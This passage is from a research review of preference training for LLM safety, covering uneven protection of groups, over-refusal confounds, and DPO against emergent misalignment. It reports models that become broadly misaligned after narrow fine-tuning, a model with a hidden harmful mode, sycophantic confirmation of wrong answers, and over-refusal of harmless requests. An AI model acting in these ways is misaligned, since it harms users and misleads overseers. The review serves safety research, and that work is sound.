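Larger models were safer on average but protected groups less evenly. The overall defence rate rose from 2% for the 1.7B version of Qwen-3 to 16% for the 32B version, and the standard deviation across groups rose from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. The larger model defended Black people in 31% of cases and people with physical disabilities in 8%. Some of this increase in variation was inevitable, because a model that refuses almost nothing treats every group alike. But the standard deviation also rose as a proportion of the defence rate, from about 0.2 to 0.4.

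Brito and colleagues conclude that safety training teaches models to protect particular groups rather than teaching them a general concept of harm. They suggest that American public debate determines which groups are protected, but they did not examine the developers' training data. Each group also had its own set of hateful statements, so the prompts differed in more than the group's name. In the paper's main example, Llama-3.3-70B refused a prompt about Mexicans and fulfilled one about Chinese people, but the two prompts tell different stories, though they share a theme and a style.

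Milder or subtler statements about disability could therefore account for some of the gap. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit using other benchmarks, found that some differences in refusal rates between groups were inflated because the mix of toxic and harmless prompts differed between groups. Prompts that differ only in the group named would be a cleaner test.

Sampling noise is a smaller concern. Brito and colleagues resampled the prompts and got 95% confidence intervals no wider than ±2.5 points. The large gaps for Black people and people with disabilities are well outside this margin. The researchers also report that no deviation changed sign in any resample, which is hard to reconcile with intervals that included zero for 31% of the English results.

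### One group and one style left out

For the DPO experiment, the researchers paired two answers to each hateful prompt. The chosen answer was a refusal by Gemini, the safest model in the audit, and the rejected answer was harmful text that the Llama model wrote. They trained the Llama model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small number of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

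These pairs have a clear contrast that some safety datasets lack. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check PKU-SafeRLHF, the source of the cybercrime pairs in the previous experiment. GPT-4o-mini classified 82.2% of the chosen answers as unsafe. This supports the earlier suggestion that methods that imitate the chosen answers, such as ORPO, were learning from harmful text.

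In one run, Brito and colleagues removed all prompts about Native Americans from the training data and tested the model on about 2,000 of those prompts. In another, they left out one of the four styles, the one that presents the prejudice as an exercise in logic, because the model resisted it least.

| Left out of training | Defence rate, before → after | Gain (points) | Share of unsafe answers eliminated |
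|---|---|---|---|
| Native Americans | 0.32 → 0.73 | 41 | 60% |
| One style of request | 0.06 → 0.39 | 33 | 35% |

With 2,000 prompts, the standard error of the 0.73 is about 1 point, but the variation between training runs could be much larger. The paper reports neither repeated runs nor random seeds. When Kumar and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-8B with the same DPO recipe and different seeds, the rate of harmful answers on one benchmark averaged 45.9%, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points. Variation of that size would be unlikely to explain a 41-point gain, but it could easily explain the difference between 41 and 33.

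The paper and its appendices don't report the number of pairs, the value of β or the defence rates on the trained groups. Without those rates, the share of the gain that transferred is unknown. Before training, the model's average defence rate across the English groups was 0.36. If the trained groups rose to 0.77, the whole gain transferred to Native Americans, but if they rose to 0.99, only 65% of it did. It is also unclear whether DPO made protection more equal, since the best-protected groups may have gained more than the others.

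Leaving out Native Americans was not an especially hard test of generalisation. Their defence rate was close to average before training, and the English data covers eight other racial, religious and national groups, whose prompts may well resemble theirs. Leaving out both mental and physical disability would have been a harder test. Disability was the least protected category in the audit, and hateful claims about it probably have less in common with those about ethnic groups.

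### Why training on more groups could help

The audit found that protection extended unevenly across groups, but the experiment found that it extended to a group left out of training. The mix of groups in the training data could explain both results.

Consider a simplified model in which two features increase the tendency to refuse. One is present in every hateful request and has weight a, while the other is specific to the target group and has weight b. If the pairs cover K groups equally, every pair raises a, but only one in K raises the weight for any given group. If all the weights start at zero and the groups are equally difficult, a will be K times as large as each b. The preference for refusing on a new group, relative to a trained one, is then

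a / (a + b) = K / (K + 1)

With one trained group, this share is half, as in the earlier example where a model learned equally from harmfulness and from the subject of computers. It rises to 80% with four groups and 92% with 12, the number left in the English data after removing Native Americans. If most of the pairs concern one group, that group's own weight grows faster than the others, and its members receive more protection than anyone else, as Black people did in the audit.

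The same formula gives 75% for a new style after training on three, so it correctly predicts weaker transfer to the style than to the group. This is only loose support, because the researchers deliberately left out the hardest style. The formula also describes the DPO margin, not the defence rate, and assumes that every pair of groups is equally similar.

More importantly, adding groups does not separate the features that all the prompts share. Every prompt here was hateful, mentioned a minority and used an elaborate scenario, so a model that refused every mention of a minority, or every elaborate scenario, would fit the training pairs as well as one that refused hateful prompts.

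### Refusing hate or refusing too much

All the rules in this table would produce a high defence rate on Native Americans, although they had no part in training:

| What the model learned to refuse | Hateful request about Native Americans | Question about Navajo history | Harmless story in an elaborate scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful requests | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Any mention of a minority | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
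| Elaborate scenarios | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| Everything | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The experiment tested only the second column. Brito and colleagues acknowledge that without harmless prompts they could not check for over-refusal, where the model refuses requests it should answer. Subtracting the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the defence rate would correct for over-refusal. If the refusal rate on harmless questions about Native Americans had also risen by 41 points, the model would be no better than before at recognising hate.

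Models already make both kinds of mistake. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* reports that the name of a group can be enough to trigger a refusal. Llama-3-8B refused 2.80% of BOLD, a set of harmless prompts, in some cases because an answer might seem discriminatory. Style causes more refusals; in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of harmless requests written to look like attempts to get past its safeguards. DPO on thousands of refusals could raise either rate.

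Preference training can, however, make models much safer without much over-refusal, at least on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Kumar and colleagues used DPO on pairs of a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one to train three models whose safeguards other developers had removed. Averaged over the models and three safety benchmarks, the rate of harmful answers fell from about 85% to 23.5%. Refusals of the harmless prompts in XSTest stayed between 0.0% and 1.6%. XSTest does not include elaborate scenarios like those in the hate-speech data, so it would not show whether a model had learned to refuse them.

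As in the cybercrime study, useless answers could count as safe, because the researchers told the judges to accept a change of subject. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of fine-tuned models whose answers became incoherent, which made judgements of their safety unreliable. Brito and colleagues did not measure how DPO affected the model's general abilities, and their human check covered answers from the original models.

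Gemini wrote every chosen answer and Llama wrote every rejected one, so style is another possible confound, as in the synthetic pairs described earlier. Copying Gemini's style alone wouldn't have raised the defence rate, because the judges counted harmful text as unsafe however politely it was written. But the model may have learned to repeat Gemini's usual refusal whenever a prompt resembled the training prompts.

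Using Llama's own refusals as the chosen answers would remove this difference. Llama already answered about a third of the prompts safely, so sampling several answers to each prompt should yield enough refusals for many pairs. The pairs would also no longer depend on Gemini refusing the prompt. Under that requirement, any group that Gemini protects poorly will contribute fewer pairs, and the training data may reproduce the inequality the researchers wanted to correct.

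### Varying the groups and adding harmless prompts

A stronger experiment would leave out each of the 13 English groups in turn. With three seeds per group, this would take 39 training runs, which is feasible for a model of this size. It would also leave out whole families of related groups, for example by training only on ethnic and religious groups and testing on disability.

Each held-out group needs its own harmless prompts. Some should be ordinary questions about the group's history or culture, and others should use the same elaborate styles as the hateful prompts. A third kind could discuss prejudice for a legitimate purpose, as when a teacher asks where a stereotype came from. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), a benchmark of safe prompts that models wrongly refuse, suggests further types, such as translation requests and conversations in which a model refuses a safe request after answering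 earlier ones.

If over-refusal appears, harmless prompts can also be added to the training data. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, the researchers sampled four answers to each harmless request written in an adversarial style and kept one that was not a refusal as a training target, which worked for 91% of the requests. A preference pair with such an answer as preferred and a refusal as rejected would contradict the rule of refusing elaborate scenarios.

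To measure how the number of training groups affects generalisation, the researchers could train on one, two, four, eight and 12 groups while keeping the total number of pairs constant. They would need several random selections of groups at each size, because training on some groups may generalise better than training on others.

*BiasFreeBench* (2025) used DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer contradicted a stereotype and the rejected one repeated it. The researchers trained models on a single type of bias or on all the types in the data, then tested them on nine types. With DPO, training on gender alone worked about as well as training on all types, whereas SFT generalised best with the full set. The researchers suspect that the gender examples were of higher quality and implicitly covered other biases, so training on one category may be enough, depending on the category.

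The gains in that study were small, however. With all types in training, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 52.41% to 58.56%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 44.28% to 43.41%. The score is the share of unbiased answers, counting both "unknown" and refusals as unbiased. The researchers used only questions without enough information to settle them, so "unknown" was the right answer. The dataset also contains questions whose context supplies the answer, and including those would have shown whether the models had started answering "unknown" indiscriminately. DPO barely changed the scores on three general benchmarks, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

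Kumar and colleagues tested some harm categories that were rare in training, but none that were absent from it. After standard DPO, the rate of harmful answers was 29.7% for categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts and 16.5% for the rest. How often a category appeared in training was clearly not the only factor, since malware made up 2.1% of the training prompts and illegal activity 26.1%, yet their harmful-answer rates were similar, at 24.2% and 21.6%. The paper does not report each category's score before training, so some of the rare categories may have been harder from the start.

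The order of training mattered too. The paper's own method presents pairs from easy to hard in three stages and updates the reference model between stages. With the same data, it reduced the rate to 7.5% in the thinly covered categories and 4.4% in the others. In single runs with Qwen3, its advantage over standard DPO grew from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 29 points at 8 billion, mainly because standard DPO did much worse in the larger model. The Native American result should therefore be repeated in a larger model before developers rely on it.

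## Preference pairs used to limit misalignment from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on narrow data can also cause harmful behaviour on unrelated topics. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned large models, including GPT-4o, to answer harmless coding requests with code containing hidden security flaws. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues recount in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) that the training also led models to suggest self-harm and express racist and sexist views in answers unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

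Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data can also misalign small models outside the training domain. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used SFT to train three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless sports recommendations. They then asked each copy 168 questions from outside its training domain, eight times each. The medical copy gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance copy 34.5% and the sports copy 27.3%. An answer counted as misaligned only if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence.

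Several researchers have tried to stop misalignment from spreading to other topics by adding a small amount of good data to the bad, sometimes as preference pairs. This is a harder test of generalisation than most of the earlier ones because the pairs cover few topics but have to prevent misalignment on all the others, while the rest of the training data encourages it.

### About 300 samples against harmful medical advice

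*Selective Generalization*, a 2025 forum post by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, describes an attempt to train Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice but behave well everywhere else. This setup stands in for cases where a trait is useful in one role and dangerous outside it, such as modest power-seeking in a model that manages workers.

The researchers had about 300 samples of HHH data, a preference dataset about being helpful, honest and harmless. These are four of the ways in which they combined it with the medical data:

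| Method | What it adds to the SFT loss on medical data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing | SFT loss on the preferred HHH answers | General alignment fell slightly |
| Upweighting | The same loss, multiplied by a larger weight | General alignment rose, but the model learned less of the medical task |
| KL penalty | A penalty for departing from the starting model's next-token probabilities on HHH data | Among the two best trade-offs |
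| DPO | DPO loss on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers | Among the two best trade-offs |

Azarbal and colleagues used the same total number of samples for DPO and the other methods, so extra data does not explain DPO's advantage over mixing. They also report that results varied little between runs.

GPT-4.1-nano rated the answers from 0 to 100. Before fine-tuning, none of Qwen3-8B's answers scored below 80, so the researchers counted every answer below 80 as misaligned. This is far stricter than Haseeb and Tahir's threshold of 30. An answer that scored 60 would count as misaligned under the 80 threshold but not under theirs, so the two studies' misalignment rates are not comparable.

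Mixing preferred HHH answers into the training data can make a model worse. According to author comments on *Selective Generalization*, some of these answers are not very aligned themselves, only better than the rejected ones, and mixing teaches the model to imitate them. DPO uses only the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, and the KL penalty does not use the answers as targets. Imitating flawed preferred answers may also have lowered OLMo's safety after ORPO training on cybercrime pairs.

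### What protection costs on the trained task

Kaczér and colleagues put numbers on a similar trade-off, although they did not test DPO. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 harmful medical answers and measured misalignment on general questions and on new medical ones. An answer counted as misaligned if GPT-4o-mini gave it less than 30 for alignment and more than 50 for coherence. The aim was again to confine the bad behaviour to medicine, so the ideal result is a low figure for general questions and a high one for medical questions:

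| Protection during training | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| KL penalty | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| 5% random safe data | 4.42% | 52.00% |
| 5% selected safe data | 1.48% | 52.35% |

The KL penalty removed 92% of the general misalignment but also 31% of the behaviour that the model was supposed to learn. Azarbal and colleagues' version probably interferes less with the intended learning, because they applied the penalty to separate alignment data. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the medical answers themselves, where it directly opposes the training. The same penalty stopped the model from learning an arithmetic task that swapped the meanings of the operators. The model scored 0%, compared with 30% after ordinary SFT.

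Random safe data worked fairly well here, which conflicts with the failure of plain mixing in *Selective Generalization*. The amounts of data were similar (5% of 5,400 is 270 samples). But the safe data here came from a broad collection of harmless requests and answers, and the lower threshold did not count mildly bad answers. Azarbal and colleagues also got better results from mixing when they replaced HHH with a more diverse safety dataset. Mixing may therefore have failed more because of the HHH answers than because of imitation in general.

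Kaczér and colleagues selected safe data by comparing how well an aligned model and several misaligned ones predicted each answer. They kept the answers with the largest relative difference, then removed refusals, which had made the model less coherent. None of the misaligned models had been trained on the dataset under test. This selection reduced general misalignment by an average of 94.3% across four kinds of harmful data. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between the methods are unreliable.

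### Rejected answers from the model's own mistakes

Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, created preference pairs while the harmful training was under way. The experiment repeated the insecure-code scenario with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and minimised a combined loss at every step:

loss = SFT loss on the code data + 0.1 × DPO loss on the pairs

The low weight keeps the pairs from outweighing the coding task. The paper omits the minus sign from the DPO term, presumably a misprint, since minimising the term as printed would favour the rejected answers.

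To build a pair, the method first has the model answer a question. A frozen copy of the model classifies the answer as ethical, neutral or non-ethical, using Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics as the standard. A non-ethical answer becomes the rejected answer. For the chosen answer, the method generates a new reply that follows the laws without refusing or mentioning them. Kolář kept all the rejected answers for later training. Four different ethical standards, including what a law-abiding and reasonable person would do, gave similar results.

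This procedure avoids two problems in the hate-speech experiment. Both answers come from the same model, so the pairs do not reward a stronger model's style. The chosen answers are also not refusals, so the pairs should not teach the model to refuse everything.

A larger Qwen3 model judged the fine-tuned model's answers to 24 harmless questions, each asked 100 times. Over five runs, the average alignment score was 91 ± 0.7 with the combined loss and 85 ± 2.1 without protection. The model learned the coding task practically as well as before, and training took about 3% longer. An alternative that adjusts the model's internal activity scored 90 ± 0.8, too close to the combined loss to tell which method is better.

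The 6-point gain is hard to interpret. Kolář found that the judge gave scores of 85 or 90 to answers it disagreed with, even when they were harmless by human standards. The average also doesn't show whether many answers were slightly worse or a few were terrible. If ordinary answers score 91, the average falls to 85 if 6.6% of answers score 0 or if every answer loses 6 points. The share of answers below a fixed threshold would have been more informative.

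Kolář also tried to correct the model with SFT alone, which uses no rejected answers, and reports that this failed. Kolář gives no figures for these attempts and does not say whether they used the same chosen answers, so they are weak evidence that the rejected answers were essential.

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some wider support for DPO as a corrective method. It found that DPO was in most cases the most effective method for restoring safety behaviour, with some loss of general ability. ORPO was the most effective of six fine-tuning methods at removing that behaviour.

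### Why a rejected answer might help

The most direct reason to use preference pairs is that DPO lowers the probability of the bad answer, whereas SFT can raise it along with that of the good answer, as happened in OPT-350M. If harmful answers on different topics depend partly on shared internal features, making one less likely may also make the others less likely.

Haseeb and Tahir found evidence that the medical, finance and sports models share part of the mechanism that causes misalignment. They ranked the attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) by how strongly each pushed the model towards misaligned answers. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. Replacing the top five heads' output with the original model's reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model. Replacing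 randomly selected heads had much less effect. Much of the medical model's misalignment remained, so the shared heads are only part of the mechanism. The test also used only nine prompts.

DPO may also interfere less with the main task, because its updates fade once the model clearly favours the good answer over the bad one, while SFT keeps pushing the model towards the good answer's wording. This could explain why upweighting the HHH data reduced task performance more than DPO did, but Azarbal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

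Kolář hypothesises that misaligned models occupy a very small region of the space of possible weights, which training can easily avoid once it has examples of what to avoid. This is in some tension with earlier work cited by Kaczér and colleagues, in which general misalignment was easier to reach than narrow misalignment because it took smaller changes to the weights.

Methods that do not use rejected answers can also work. In *Selective Generalization*, the KL penalty, which uses no rejected answers, worked about as well as DPO. Kaczér and colleagues' selected data contained only good answers, although the selection relied on the contrast between good and bad behaviour. DPO and the KL penalty both compare the model with an earlier version of itself, so that comparison may matter more than the rejected answers.

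Another possibility is that training a model on text it wrote itself helps. *Some Generalizations of Emergent Misalignment*, a preliminary report on a university class project, found that training models on their own regenerated answers improved alignment and coherence, while training on answers from other models did harm. In Kolář's method, the model writes both answers in each pair. But when Kaczér and colleagues replaced the random safe answers with the model's own, general misalignment fell on two of their four datasets and rose slightly on the other two. A commenter on *Selective Generalization* expected mixing to behave much like the KL penalty if the starting model had written the answers, and the authors agreed this was worth testing.

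Response length is another confound. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to undo emergent misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from response length. When the researchers equalised the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Kolář reports that the combined loss restored good behaviour from every stage of the harmful training, but does not report the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, so a preference for longer or shorter replies could have contributed.

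### How close the corrective data must be

Kolář's paper does not say which questions the preference pairs came from. It describes the recovery runs as using "the reference set of questions", which could mean the 24 test questions. If so, the model was trained on the test questions, and the result would show that DPO can correct answers to questions used in training, but not that the correction generalises. The method can also correct only misbehaviour that it detects, and it missed a model with a hidden harmful mode until something activated that mode.

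The HHH samples in *Selective Generalization* were separate from the test questions, but the two may still have had a lot in common. Azarbal and colleagues say the samples did not robustly cover the situations where misalignment appeared, but they did not measure the overlap.

Their other experiments suggest that it matters a great deal how close the corrective examples are to the narrow training topic. They trained Gemma-2B on problems about greatest common divisors in which any answer the user proposed was correct. The model learned to agree, and afterwards confirmed wrong answers about this topic, other areas of maths, capital cities and medicine. It stopped confirming wrong answers about greatest common divisors only when the training included examples of correcting users on that topic, rather than on more distant ones.

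A simple model shows why a few corrective topics may not be enough. Suppose that weight a raises the tendency to give harmful answers on every topic, while weight b does so only in medicine. The medical data requires a + b = 2. If training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, both are 1, and half of the harmful tendency spreads to all other topics. Now add good answers about capital cities, which have their own weight c and require a + c = 0. The smallest solution becomes a = 2/3, b = 4/3 and c = −2/3. The model behaves perfectly on capital cities, but two-thirds of the original spread remains everywhere else. With good answers on K separate topics,

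a = 2 / (K + 2)

so it would take 18 topics to reduce the spread to a tenth of its original size. More samples on the same topic would make no difference. The calculation applies to DPO as well as SFT if the two set the same targets, and it treats all topics as equally unlike one another.

Some real topics are more alike than others, and a toy experiment by Azarbal and colleagues shows how this affects generalisation. They trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to match words and points on a plane with colours, then retrained it with the colours reversed for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Adding one word from another category to the training data usually restored accuracy on little beyond that word. With five words from a category such as food or animals, accuracy also began to recover on categories absent from the added data.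 A single random string, however, restored much of the accuracy on other random strings. Accuracy was hardest to restore on words about negative emotions, and restoring it there rarely helped other categories, probably because these words are so similar to the ones with reversed colours.

All of this work used ordinary SFT, so it does not show whether the effects of training on preference pairs would generalise further. It suggests that a test with pairs should separately measure how far the corrective data is from the test questions and how far it is from the harmful data.

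### Whether larger models behave the same

The two experiments with preference pairs used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Kaczér and colleagues found a similar pattern in models with 7 and 32 billion. Their result is encouraging for KL penalties and safe data, but it is not evidence about DPO.

Larger models may need more correction. Betley and colleagues found stronger misalignment from narrow fine-tuning in GPT-4o than in smaller Qwen models, although later researchers reliably produced it in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, a 2026 paper, tested five synthetic domains and found that misalignment spread much further when the harmful training concerned a task that the aligned model had learned well. The comparison covered only six tasks. Larger models have usually learned more tasks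 well, so if the pattern holds outside synthetic data, a few hundred preference pairs that protect an 8-billion-parameter model may not be enough for a much larger one.
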